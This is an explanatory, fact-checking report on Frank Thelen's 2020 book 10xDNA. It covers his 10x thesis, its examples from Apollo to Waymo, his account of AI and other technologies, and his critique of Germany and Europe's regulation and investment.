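# Frank Thelen's book "10xDNA" (2020) and its account of artificial intelligence

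## Frank Thelen, the book and the idea of tenfold improvement

*10xDNA: Das Mindset der Zukunft* ("The Mindset of the Future") is a popular book about technology by the German investor Frank Thelen, published in May 2020. Tech.eu's *Europe needs a shift in mindset to position itself for the future* (2020) summed it up as a picture of the world in about ten years. Thelen expects artificial intelligence and several other technologies to improve exponentially and to reshape the economy together. He argues that the United States and China took most of the profit from the internet, and that Europe will miss the next round as well unless it aims for tenfold improvements instead of gains of a few per cent. He calls a tenfold improvement "10x", a term from Silicon Valley, and the mindset of seeking one "10xDNA".

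Thelen was born in Bonn in 1975 and has founded companies since he was 18. He writes in *Hey, it's me, Frank* that the early ones had mixed success. Twisd, which made a router for connecting office networks to the internet, raised 1.4 million marks of venture capital in 1997, prepared to go public and went bankrupt when the dot-com bubble burst. Ip.labs, which made software for ordering photo prints online, did far better, and Fujifilm bought it in 2008. Thelen heads Freigeist Capital, a firm he and two partners founded in 2017 to invest in young technology companies. Most Germans know him as an investor on *Die Höhle der Löwen*, the German version of *Shark Tank*, where he appeared from 2014 to 2020 and returned in 2025.

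Thelen's own company, Frank Thelen Media, published the German original. An English edition, *10xDNA: Mindset for a Thriving Future*, followed in November 2020. Tech.eu gives the date as 24 November, but the bookseller Lehmanns lists it as 11 November. In October 2021, Goldmann, a Munich imprint of Penguin Random House, published a paperback it billed as updated and revised.

It is less clear than the cover suggests that Thelen wrote the book alone. The library supplier OverDrive's page *Frank Thelen* lists a Markus Schorn as an author of both the German and the English e-book, and so does the e-book service Perlego's entry for *10xDNA* (2020). Neither explains his role. The paperback's title page carries only Thelen's name, and his own page, *Books by Frank Thelen*, mentions no co-author. Schorn may have written part of the text, or researched or edited it. The preface is in the first person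 and signed "Frank", and the argument is plainly Thelen's.

The paperback runs to about 270 pages. The first part covers the moon landing, Silicon Valley, China and "the foundations behind 10x". The second, "toolkit of the future" (*Baukasten der Zukunft*), covers the technologies. It opens with the chapter on artificial intelligence, which at twenty pages is the longest. Later chapters cover daily life (transport, food, health, the "human 2.0"), the start-ups in which Freigeist invests, and the mindset and methods of people who think in 10x. One chapter, "10xDNA on the financial markets", has no counterpart in Perlego's contents list for the 2020 e-book. Thelen had since started a fund company called 10xDNA. He has a financial stake in the future he describes and doesn't hide it.

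### What tenfold means in numbers

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period, so that each gain builds on the earlier ones. Something that improves at a yearly rate *r* is (1 + *r*)ⁿ times as good after *n* years. Its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as good, is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years. Small differences in the rate make very large differences in the result:

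| Improvement per year | After ten years | Doubling time | Time to reach tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.28 times as good | 28 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times as good | 7 years | 24 years |
| 26% | 10 times as good | 3 years | 10 years |

In *10xDNA*, Thelen (2020) writes that most chief executives are satisfied with improvements of 2 to 3% a year. He contrasts them with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who sees even a 10% improvement as doing the same thing as before. Thelen concludes that a company has to "think exponentially" and take new routes to be ten times better than a competitor.

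That sentence combines two separate ideas, since tenfold describes the size of a gain and exponential growth describes its pace. A new design can bring a tenfold gain at once and then no further gain, while growth of 10% a year also produces a tenfold gain after about 24 years. A claim of 10x therefore means little unless the reader knows what improved, compared with what, and over what period. Thelen is often vague about these points in his examples.

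### The Apollo programme

Thelen calls the moon landing the first real 10x project in history. In 1961 President Kennedy set a goal that looked out of reach, which is why people now call any such project a moonshot. More than 400,000 people worked on it at its height. Some of the pioneers then settled around Stanford University, where they founded companies and brought their habit of thinking bigger. Thelen traces this influence through the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Robert Noyce, one of its founders, went on to start Intel and advise the young Steve Jobs. Other people from Fairchild set up the venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia, which later backed Google and YouTube.

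The family tree is real, but Thelen is wrong to write that Noyce and Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments developed the microchip for the moon programme. Both men had their inventions by 1959, two years before Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing. Apollo was an important early customer.

The number ten comes from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Thelen quotes him as writing "at the time" that rockets would have to become ten times as powerful, adds that this seemed hopeless, and says Kennedy kept to the plan anyway. The passage was already in the first edition, whose opening pages are available from the library lending service Onleihe (2020). Thelen's source is probably von Braun's letter of 29 April 1961 to Vice President Lyndon Johnson, where the factor of ten favours the United States. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, von Braun (1961) wrote that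 the country had "an excellent chance of beating the Soviets" to a crewed landing, because a landing required a tenfold jump over the rockets the Soviets then had. This made the Soviet lead much less important. Thelen also gets the order of events wrong, since Kennedy had von Braun's advice about the factor of ten before he committed himself. Von Braun was replying to questions from a presidential memorandum of 20 April, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's record of the letter (1961), and Kennedy went before Congress on 25 May.

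Thelen's cost figures are far too high. He writes that the United States spent 2.5% of its GDP, or $25 billion a year, on the new technologies. According to the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, Project Apollo cost $25.8 billion in total between 1960 and 1973, an average of less than $2 billion a year. NASA's entire budget over the same period was $49.4 billion. At its peak in 1966, NASA took about 4.4% of the federal budget, CBS News reported in *Apollo 11*. Federal spending was then less than a fifth of GDP, so NASA's whole budget came to under 1% of GDP.

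It is unclear how the error arose. American GDP reached about $1 trillion in 1969, and $25 billion is 2.5% of that, so someone may have divided the cost of the whole programme by a single year's GDP and then mistaken the result for an annual figure. Thelen's $25 billion may instead come from the average of $24 billion a year that the space journalist Leonard David reported from an earlier Planetary Society analysis. That average is already in 2019 dollars, however, and Thelen multiplies his $25 billion by four to reach "today's value", so he would have corrected for inflation twice.

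The correction helps Thelen's case, since it is much easier to ask a government to spend 0.25% of GDP on a moonshot in an average year than 2.5%.

### Gmail and SpaceX

Gmail is the example that best fits exponential growth. Google launched the service in 2004 and promised each user one gigabyte of storage, 250 times what Yahoo offered. Storage cost about $4 per gigabyte, and Google was planning for many hundreds of millions of users, so Thelen sees a potential loss in the billions. He writes that no German financial controller would have approved the plan, for fear of losing his job. The Gmail team assumed that storage would keep getting cheaper, and the price did fall to a few cents per gigabyte.

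If "a few cents" means four, and the price only fell that far in 2020, storage became a hundred times cheaper in sixteen years. On those assumptions, the capacity a dollar buys grew by about 33% a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. A tenfold increase in a decade requires only 26% a year. The size of the risk is less certain. In the English edition on Perlego, the plan was for 100 million users, which at $4 each comes to $400 million, not billions. Either sum would have been due only if all the users had filled their gigabyte at once.

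Disk manufacturers, rather than Google, did most of the work that made storage a hundred times cheaper over the years. The Gmail team offered a product for which storage costs had not yet fallen far enough, relying on the trend to continue. Planning around a trend in this way is a skill, and perhaps the most useful thing in the chapter for a company that invents nothing itself, though it goes badly if the trend stops.

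Thelen attributes the success of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX to Musk's "first-principles thinking", which means breaking a problem down to its physical basics, ignoring how others have solved it, and asking what the laws of physics and chemistry allow. Musk first tried to buy and refurbish old Russian rockets. When that failed, he broke rocket design down into its basic problems (aerodynamics, thermodynamics, fuel, engines), and his team designed a new rocket around cheap parts that industry already made. According to Thelen, this cut the launch price from $18,500 to under $3,000 per kilogram of cargo.

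That is a little more than a sixfold reduction. A tenfold cut would have meant $1,850. Thelen says that reusable rockets should make spaceflight many times cheaper, without explicitly claiming that SpaceX achieved a tenfold cut. But the reduction appears in a chapter about 10x, so a quick reader will take it as an example. A sixfold cut is still remarkable for an industry that had been building rockets for half a century. Spread evenly over the eighteen years between the founding of SpaceX in 2002 and the book, however, it is about 11% a year, close to the rate that Page dismisses as more of the same.

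### Google X and Waymo

Thelen's last American example is X, formerly Google X, the division that Google's parent company Alphabet runs to develop moonshots outside its main business. He reduces its method to a diagram with three parts: a huge problem, a radical solution and a breakthrough technology. This closely follows X's own definition, including the condition that the breakthrough should offer some hope of success within five to ten years. The slogan "Aim for 10X, not 10%" also comes from X.

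Astro Teller, the head of X, goes further in a line that Thelen sets in large type: it is often easier to make something ten times better than to make it 10% better. The idea is that a tenfold goal forces people to drop the old design instead of working to improve it slightly. This may well be right about motivation, but it fits poorly with Thelen's own numbers on the odds of success, since only a handful of the roughly 100 ideas that X examines each year get a team. According to X's *Bringing Moonshots to Market*, the projects that get through do not fit venture investors' usual checklist and need longer timelines, so X arranged for a separate fund that backs only such projects. Thelen's chapter consists mostly of successes, so it does not show how often the approach works.

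Thelen describes Waymo, the self-driving car company, at greater length than any other winner. It began in 2009 as a Google project under the Stanford professor Sebastian Thrun and opened a commercial taxi service in Phoenix in 2018. Thelen writes that Waymo cut the cost of the equipment in each car by 90%, from $150,000. That leaves $15,000, which makes this the only exactly tenfold price reduction in the chapter, though he gives it as a percentage.

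On the same page he writes that Waymo has raised "über drei Billionen Dollar" (more than three trillion dollars) from outside investors. No company in the world had a stock market value that high when the paperback appeared. The figure is almost certainly a translation error, since the English "billion" is *Milliarde* in German, and Waymo's first outside funding round, in 2020, came to about $3 billion. The thousandfold error does not affect the argument, but it remains in the revised edition.

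The next two pages of the paperback present six more projects under a heading about Google X projects already in use around the world. Thelen reports that X had stopped one of them, Foghorn, which made fuel from seawater, because the fuel was too expensive. Two others had also closed before the paperback appeared, which he does not mention. Makani built wind turbines that flew on a tether like kites, and X posted its farewell to the project, "A Long and Windy Road", on 18 February 2020, three months before the first German edition. Loon was meant to bring the internet to remote areas by balloon. Alphabet gave it up in January 2021, nine months before the paperback, and X now lists it as discontinued; BNN Bloomberg (2024) counted it among the "infamous flops". Wing's delivery drones were flying, but in what Thelen calls a public beta test in Australia and Finland. Malta, which stores energy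 in molten salt, and the health company Verily had left X to become separate companies.

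## What the book says about AI and the other technologies

Thelen's main argument is about what happens when many technologies mature in the same decade, whereas the projects at X each succeed or fail on their own. In its strongest form, the argument is roughly as follows. Four technologies (microchips, the internet, the cloud and smartphones) changed daily life within thirty years, and the internet era alone created companies worth more than $7 trillion, by Thelen's count. About ten more are now leaving the laboratory. Because they share a digital basis, engineers can combine them with each other and with the first four, and one of them, artificial intelligence, speeds up several of the others. The next wave should therefore be larger than the last, and Europe should not wait until the outcome is clear.

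### The two waves of innovation

Thelen sets out the two waves most clearly in *We desperately need a new mindset*, an interview that the German software company ELO published during the pandemic. The four older technologies made up the first wave. The second includes AI, 3D printing, 5G mobile networks, cloud computing, robots, blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), synthetic biology and advances in green energy. He says these are "nearly finished in the labs" and about to enter the market. Cloud computing is in both lists. In the second, he may have meant edge computing, which processes data close to where it is produced, such as in a car or factory.

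Thelen's case for urgency depends mostly on his claim that the technologies are "nearly finished" in laboratories, because a company could safely wait for a technology that was twenty years off. But the claim doesn't fit several of the technologies on his list. Factories had used robots since the 1960s, 3D printers had been on sale since the 1980s, and Bitcoin had run on a blockchain since 2009. In his description of the book, Thelen also calls flying cars, autonomous driving, 3D-printed houses and lab-grown meat "already a reality", which is hard to reconcile with "nearly finished".

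The two statements are compatible if entering the market means becoming cheap and reliable enough for ordinary customers. The Gmail story supports that reading, since disk storage was an old product in 2004 and only its price had to change. But then each technology needs a target price and a date, and Thelen seldom gives either in his short accounts.

Thelen cites Tesla as evidence that the second wave has begun. In the preface, he writes that Tesla overtook the largest German carmaker in January 2020, with a market value of $100 billion, and that a month later it was worth more than Volkswagen and BMW together. He sees this as the first defeat of Germany's most important established industry by a newcomer. However, a share price measures what investors expect, and Volkswagen was still selling about thirty times as many cars. The figures show that many investors had come to share something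 like Thelen's view by early 2020, which is some support for it, but they could have been wrong too.

### How the toolkit grew

Thelen wrote the first version of *10xDNA*'s "toolkit of the future" at the end of 2017 for his autobiography, *Startup-DNA*. He recalls in the preface that he only wanted to explain how certain technologies work and give a few exciting examples. Then it struck him that, if he was right, the effects on the world would be dramatic, and Europe would be reduced to supplying data to the United States and China.

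The toolkit filled the last quarter of the autobiography's 288 pages, or about 70 pages, according to a review on the German technology blog Basic Thinking. It fills 118 pages in the *10xDNA* paperback.

| Technology | Toolkit in *Startup-DNA* (2018), per Basic Thinking | *10xDNA* paperback (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | listed | chapter of 20 pages |
| 5G and the internet of things | listed | chapter of 18 pages, with edge computing |
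| Blockchain | listed | chapter of 16 pages |
| Robots | listed, with electric transport | chapter of 14 pages, with automation |
| Big data | listed | no chapter |
| Cloud computing | listed | no chapter |
| Energy | not listed | chapter of 14 pages |
| 3D printing | not listed | chapter of 10 pages |
| Synthetic biology and gene editing | not listed | chapter of 10 pages |
| "Era 3.0" | not listed | chapter of 14 pages |

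Thelen's 2018 toolkit was mostly information technology. By 2021 he had added power supply, manufacturing and living cells, though Basic Thinking's list may be incomplete. The additions make his thesis much bolder, because a company can copy a program to a billion phones at almost no cost, while every battery needs material and a factory.

*The technology kit will enable us to reinvent the world*, an undated overview on Thelen's website, goes further still and sorts nineteen technologies into three eras. It adds "new space" (satellites that observe the earth and bring fast internet to remote areas) to the second wave. The third era holds technologies that are not yet ready for the market: brain-computer interfaces, life extension, quantum computing, nuclear fusion and the "singularity". The overview is a little careless, as its entry for blockchain repeats the text about robots word for word.

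### Artificial intelligence

The AI chapter runs from page 66 to page 85 of the paperback, and its text is not freely available. Goldmann's excerpt stops at page 27, and Onleihe's preview of the first edition ends in the passage on the moon landing. This report therefore leaves open how the chapter defines AI, how it explains machine learning and which forecasts it makes. Thelen's other pages and interviews give a fair idea of his general view, but they can't replace the chapter.

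Thelen expects AI to affect nearly every industry and every aspect of life, and he calls it a "catalyst" for many of the other technologies in the second wave. AI relies on data, which he describes to ELO as probably "the most valuable asset of our future". He says data make self-driving cars and better traffic routing possible, and in medicine allow faster drug development, earlier diagnosis and treatment fitted to the patient.

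The most specific AI forecast in the opening chapters comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Thelen prints in large type Schmidt's prediction that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The revised paperback came out in October 2021, but Thelen doesn't say in it whether China had caught up by 2020.

He supports the forecast with a list of Chinese efforts. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing planned $2 billion for a national AI institute and a business park with room for 400 AI companies, and Hangzhou planned a park of its own for more than $1 billion. Alibaba, the online retailer based in Hangzhou, announced $15 billion for research, including AI and quantum computers. A training programme begun in 2018 was meant to reach 500 teachers and 5,000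 students in five years. It started with 100 teachers and 300 students, a rate that would meet the target for teachers but reach only 1,500 students.

Thelen also cites estimates that a Chinese person spends 50 times as much through mobile payment as an American, orders food by app ten times as often and generates 300 times as much movement data. The last figure is hard to take literally, since Americans with smartphones also generate location data all day. Nearly everything Thelen lists is an input, such as money, students or data. His assumption that these will lead to better AI is plausible, but he offers no measure of how good Chinese AI was. The general research budget was to grow by only 7% a year, and at that rate it would take 34 years to increase tenfold.

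Thelen is hopeful about jobs. He reports that people in China see AI as the labour market of the future, and that some parents have their children learn programming in kindergarten. He tells ELO that digital technology in general has made opportunities more numerous and more evenly spread than ever. He says that anyone can access humanity's knowledge for free, and that cheap computing and rapid prototyping let people develop an innovation without much starting capital. He adds that those who don't act now will probably fall behind.

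Equal access to tools can still lead to very unequal results, and Thelen doesn't resolve this tension. He himself complains that two countries took nearly all the profit from the internet, even though it was open to everyone.

Thelen's later statements about work are blunter. *Podcast „ungeskriptet“* (2026), a notice in his own newsroom, reports him as saying that AI could already do much of traditional office work and that most people are unprepared for the pace. The notice came nearly six years after the first edition, so it shows how his thinking developed but is little evidence of what the chapter argues.

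Thelen hardly discusses misuse in the opening chapters. In his account of Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, he mentions a face recognition tool that identifies people so that users can buy the clothes those people are wearing. He presents it as one of several clever shopping features and doesn't discuss who else might want to identify strangers from a video. The paperback's cover text says that the age of exponential progress "holds risks", but doesn't name any.

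In his overview of the three eras, Thelen calls superhuman AI the singularity. He defines this as the point at which AI continues to develop itself and humans no longer control it, and adds that it is then "smarter" than the people who made it. These things need not happen together. A program could design better successors while people could still switch it off, and people could lose control of a system no smarter than they are. Thelen expects fusion power to take another 25 to 30 years and hopes that brain-computer links will cure diseases within 10 to 20, but he gives no date for the singularity. He also doesn't say whether anyone should try to prevent it, which is odd since his definition includes the loss of human control.

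In the preface, Thelen writes that the world will not always find the right answers if only the United States and China discuss whether and how to regulate AI. He adds that Europe will have a say only if its economy still matters, but he doesn't specify there which rules Europe should argue for.

### Robots, biology, energy and quantum computing

*The technology kit will enable us to reinvent the world* predicts that robots will find more and more uses in homes and industry and drive automation forward. The prediction has no number or date, so it could hardly turn out false. Tech.eu mentions robotic kitchens among the book's examples. By 2026 Thelen was much more definite, saying in the podcast that humanoid robots were fully developed and that only production still had to be scaled up.

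Synthetic biology means redesigning organisms so that they do something useful, such as producing a drug. Thelen expects "fundamental medical breakthroughs in the coming years" from new techniques such as CRISPR-Cas9 together with better data analysis. CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing tool in which a short guide molecule leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts the DNA, and the cell's own repair process then disables the gene or inserts a new piece. The link to computing is sound but limited. DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, so software can search it for a gene that may cause a disease, and a laboratory can use CRISPR to test whether it does.

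Thelen regards storage as the biggest problem of solar and wind power. He writes that Malta, the former X project, solved it with molten salt, and that a start-up in Freigeist's portfolio has, as far as he knows, found an even better solution using nanotechnology. He also says the world needs new storage now. That need would be hard to explain if Malta had solved the problem, so he presumably means that Malta's method works but is not yet cheap or widespread. He gives no cost or efficiency figures for comparing the two products. He believes fusion will one day supply endless clean energy, but he treats it as a supplement because the wait will be long.

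A quantum computer uses the behaviour of very small systems, such as single atoms, to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. The first edition's description, which the Belgian radio station BRF1 reproduced in 2020, lists quantum computing among five technologies that will profoundly change the world, but the paperback's cover text omits it. The book has no separate chapter on it. Thelen's website assigns it to the third era, so it probably shares the fourteen pages of "Era 3.0" with several other subjects.

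This placement is more cautious than the advertising. Thelen doesn't include quantum computers among the technologies he calls nearly finished, and he says outright that third-era technologies are not ready for the market. He gives route planning as an example of a use for quantum computers, but the general quantum method known in 2020 for such searches only reduced the number of steps to its square root, for instance from a million to a thousand. Simulating molecules would have been a stronger example.

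### How the technologies are supposed to speed each other up

Thelen argues that the technologies in the toolkit should achieve more together than separately because their "digital origin" allows them to be combined and AI acts as a catalyst.

Thelen's best evidence for combination comes from the first wave, where each layer made the next one cheaper to build. He describes how people in China use WeChat, a smartphone app, to pay, buy bus tickets and book restaurants. A founder who wants to start a bike-sharing service there finds customers already on the platform and used to paying by phone. Pinduoduo, a shopping service whose discounts rise as more people join an order, spread through WeChat in the same way.

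Suppose the value of a product depends on three components multiplied together, and each improves by 8% a year. The product's value then grows by about 26% a year (1.08³ ≈ 1.26), or tenfold in a decade, although each component has only about doubled. Thelen doesn't make this calculation, but it is probably the best defence of his optimism.

Self-driving cars show how the loop might work in practice. Thelen's remarks on data, networks and AI fit together as follows:

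1. Cars with cameras and other sensors record the road and how people behave on it. Cheaper sensors, such as Waymo's, allow more of these cars.
2. A mobile network carries the recordings to a data centre. Thelen expects 5G to handle large amounts of data reliably and in real time.
3. Engineers use the recordings to train a machine-learning program. The computer adjusts the program's internal numbers, over and over, until its predictions match what happened on the road.
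4. The improved program goes back to every car, where an on-board computer runs it. This is edge computing.
5. Better rides attract more passengers, the operator buys more cars, and these record more data.

The fifth step matters most because it turns technologies that merely work together into a cycle in which each round of improvement makes the next possible. It also gives Thelen a good argument for moving quickly, since the company that starts first collects data first.

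Some of the other steps are weaker. 5G may help, but the loop works without it. A car has to brake whether or not it has a signal, so the on-board computer must make that decision, and most recordings can be uploaded once the car is back at the depot. Waymo opened its taxi service in 2018, before the first 5G phones went on sale. Additional data also become less useful over time, because another hour on an empty motorway improves the program very little and dangerous situations remain rare.

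Slow steps outside the computer are a bigger problem for the toolkit as a whole. If a drug takes two years to find and eight to test, and AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls only from ten years to 8.2, because it still takes time to see whether patients get better. The multiplication above works only where every component improves, which Thelen assumes will be the normal case.

Thelen also assumes that progress in one field carries over to others. Recordings of traffic don't help with gene editing or batteries, but the method could carry over if the same kind of machine learning that predicts a pedestrian's next step can also predict how a molecule will fold or a battery will age. His thesis holds only if "catalyst" means something like this, and this part of the argument depends more than any other on how good AI becomes.

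## The call for a new attitude in Germany, and the book's reception

Who owns AI matters a great deal if it speeds up everything else, and Thelen warns in the preface that Europe may own very little of it. He writes that by the end of 2017 Europe had "lost" the internet and the cloud. The United States and China had built technology giants, while no important technology company had appeared "bei uns" ("here") since the German software maker SAP, founded in 1972. After Tesla passed the German carmakers in market value, he concluded that an established industry could be lost too. If Europe also misses the next wave of technology, he expects it to become a mere supplier of data. He thinks it could be irrelevant within ten years and that people vastly underestimate the danger.

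The remark about SAP is fair if "here" means Germany. Wirecard, a payments company that had joined the country's leading share index in 2018, collapsed in a fraud scandal a month after the first edition came out. The remark is too strong for Europe as a whole, because the Dutch company ASML, founded in 1984, is the only maker of machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Why Thelen wants a third power

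Thelen believes the world needs at least three strong powers to find fair answers to its largest problems, such as climate change and the regulation of AI. He doesn't explain why three would be fairer than two. Presumably a third power could stop the other two from making a deal at everyone else's expense.

The EU's AI Act is a useful test of this argument, since the EU passed it in 2024 with very few leading AI developers of its own. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *EU-Fesseln für die Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that the law counts as a blueprint for containing the risks of AI. The EU had this influence without a Google of its own because AI companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people.

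Economic worries have since led the EU to weaken the rules, which partly supports Thelen. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act, amid talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness. More of the act took effect in August, but Bergt (2026) reported in *Wasserzeichen fürs KI-Bild* that the EU had postponed important parts. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic of the act calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels merely bought itself time.

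### The comparison with China

Thelen describes China's plan to become the leading technological power by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic, as a moonshot for a whole country. He attributes its chances to "four Os":

- Optimism: technological progress moves China forward.
- Opportunities: government investment creates strategic openings.
- Openness: people try new things.
- Opportunism: people are determined to seize the openings.

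AI is central to the plan. Thelen reports that China aims to become the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030 and that its government has ordered every primary and secondary school to offer AI courses. He contrasts China's appetite for new technology with the scepticism many Germans still feel towards digital services. In China, even a roadside flower seller takes payment by phone, and drivers of NIO electric cars can order a van to come and charge them.

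These examples show openness, but much of it could have had other causes. Few Chinese people had credit cards when WeChat introduced payments, so paying by phone replaced cash, while in Germany it had to compete with bank cards that worked well. The Chinese government also blocked Facebook and most of Google's services, which left the market to domestic companies. Thelen himself credits subsidies, state-backed funds, venture capital and special zones with looser regulation. A German founder can't acquire any of these structural advantages by thinking bigger.

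Thelen also writes that China's progress in electric cars, payments, AI and drones involves "only little state intervention". This is hard to reconcile with the country's five-year plans and subsidies, and it was even harder to defend by the time the revised paperback came out in October 2021. Chinese regulators had stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, in November 2020, and had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021.

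Shenzhen is Thelen's main example of what the Chinese attitude can achieve. He writes that it was a fishing town of fewer than 60,000 people forty years ago, became China's first special economic zone in 1989, and now has 40 million inhabitants. The zone dates from 1980, and China's 2020 census counted 17.6 million people in the city. His starting figure is harder to assess, because the old market town was small but the county that became Shenzhen in 1979 had roughly 300,000 inhabitants. Even from the larger base, the population grew almost sixtyfold, so Thelen is right to call the city a 10x story.

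Thelen's claim that about 70% of the world's smartphones come from Shenzhen is also hard to believe. Samsung, which sold about a fifth of all smartphones, closed its last Chinese phone factory in 2019, and about half of all iPhones came from Zhengzhou, far to the north. Shenzhen would have had to make nearly all the remaining phones in the world. His account of the supply chain is more credible. Huawei, Tencent, the drone maker DJI and the carmaker BYD all have their headquarters in the city, and a founder there can get a 3D-printed prototype in less than a day. He repeats a saying that a month of research and development elsewhere takes a week in Shenzhen. Most of that gain would come from having suppliers nearby.

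### What Thelen thinks is wrong with Germany

In the ELO interview, Thelen says that most managers in German companies focus on avoiding mistakes and collecting their next annual bonus. He blames the country's "error culture" more than the managers. He also says that prosperity has made the economy complacent, that the law adapts too slowly to new technology, and that public authorities are overwhelmed by paperwork. According to Thelen, many people died during the pandemic because health departments lacked digital processes, but he gives no figure.

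Thelen therefore argues that companies should plan in decades and ignore quarterly results. He wants the state to pass laws faster, digitise its offices and spend much more on research and development. He also says Germany should copy President Macron's willingness to invest in start-ups, and that Europe should aim to lead the world market in at least one of the new technologies.

Some of this fits Germany less well than it sounds. A charitable foundation owns almost all of Bosch, so the company has no shareholders pressing for good quarterly results, yet it has not become the kind of technology giant Thelen wants. Germany already spends about 3% of its GDP on research and development, while France spends a little over 2%, so the difference Thelen admires must lie in how France treats start-ups.

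Bonuses are also a matter of incentives rather than attitude. A manager who loses this year's bonus if a project fails, and gets nothing if it succeeds eight years from now, has good reason to be cautious. A company could change that incentive by rewriting the contract.

Thelen makes his most direct charge in the passage on Waymo. He writes that many of Waymo's solutions used technologies that European companies had left unused for years because they lacked the courage to invest in such risky projects. He names no company there, but a good example is the work of Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University Munich. In 1995, fourteen years before Google started its project, the team sent a converted Mercedes from Munich to Denmark, and the car drove itself most of the way.

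Lack of money can't explain why no German carmaker was first to develop self-driving cars. Google spent about $1.1 billion on them from 2009 to 2015, according to documents from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. Volkswagen spent more than €13 billion on research and development in 2015 alone. This comparison, which concerns a large, rich company, is probably the best evidence for Thelen's thesis about attitude.

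### The GDPR and American companies

Thelen tells ELO that the GDPR makes it "virtually impossible" for German companies to use data, "while the big players from the USA are exempt". US companies are not legally exempt. Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to any company that processes personal data as part of the activities of an office or subsidiary in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also applies to companies with no presence in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitor how people there behave. Google and Facebook have subsidiaries in Ireland, and the GDPR would apply to their processing of European users' data even if they had none.

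Authorities have also enforced it against them. The French data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, well over a year before the book came out. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion.

Thelen may mean, more defensibly, that a law that applies to everyone can still favour the largest American companies. An American company can develop a product at home with data about Americans, which the GDPR generally doesn't cover, and then bring it to Europe. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers over many more customers. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology providers that websites use for tasks such as advertising and audience measurement. Just after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these providers for visitors from the EU. The market became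 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share relative to its competitors.

The best direct measurement of how much less data European companies use comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues. They used a large cloud provider's records to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the trend among the American companies implied. They estimate that the GDPR acted like a 20% increase in the cost of data.

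These large effects support Thelen's complaint that the law holds companies back, but they fall far short of "virtually impossible". The study also doesn't show how much innovation Europe lost, because some of the missing data may have been useless, and storing less personal data was one of the law's aims. The GDPR doesn't cover data unrelated to identifiable people, such as most readings from a machine tool. Such data may be more valuable to German industry than personal data.

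Thelen's two worries about data also conflict. He fears that Europe will merely supply data to the United States and China, but the GDPR is one of the few laws that restrict sending personal data out of Europe. Meta received its record fine for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Loosening the GDPR in general would help both German companies and their American competitors.

The European Commission has proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, that would change the GDPR itself. In April 2026 the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) thought the package could realistically take effect at the end of the year. The firm expected Parliament and the member states to make substantial changes first, and did not rule out that the package would fail.

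### Capital, markets and research spending

Many economists and politicians do not blame Europe's lag on a lack of courage. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report for the European Commission in September 2024. Like Thelen, he was struck by the lack of giant companies, finding that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had been set up from scratch in the previous fifty years. He argued that Europe has ideas and ambition but fails to turn its inventions into large businesses.

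A start-up that succeeds in Munich soon needs tens or hundreds of millions of euros to grow. Draghi reports that the EU raises only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China. Bank loans are a poor substitute. The European AI industry group EAIF (2025) complains that start-ups can't borrow against their algorithms, models or data because banks have no common way of valuing them.

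When the German company then wants to sell abroad, it faces up to 27 systems of tax, employment and insolvency law, despite the EU's single market. An American competitor starts with more than 300 million customers who mostly share a language and a body of federal law. New rules can add to the problem. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told Coulter and Dharampal-Hornby of the news site Sifted that, without a harmonised baseline for the AI Act, each country would enforce its own version. In 15 interviews for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*, experts said the main obstacle was poor coordination between the act and other European laws, rather than the act itself.

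Many founders solve both problems by leaving. Draghi reported that nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Thelen gives a related example when he lists Spotify, a Swedish company, among the successes of the American investor Kleiner Perkins, but he does not draw this conclusion.

According to Draghi, European companies also spent about €270 billion less on research and innovation than American ones in 2021. The largest European research budgets have long belonged to carmakers, so Europe gets better cars from its research money, while the United States gets software and chips. In *Ending European tech stagnation*, Bajraktari and Loesekrug-Pietri (2025) also reject the idea that Europe lacks talent or innovative spirit, and point to fragmented markets and cautious investment.

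This explanation fits young companies well, since they can't grow on attitude alone. It fits Volkswagen less well, since it had money and customers in every European country. Some people who know the field also side with Thelen. The AI researcher and founder Tina Klüwer says in Bechtle's *We already have everything we need for technological success* that Germany has the education, research, industry and capital it needs. Finger, writing in the economics journal *Intereconomics*, complains that American companies focused on growth while Europe focused on "concerns and security".

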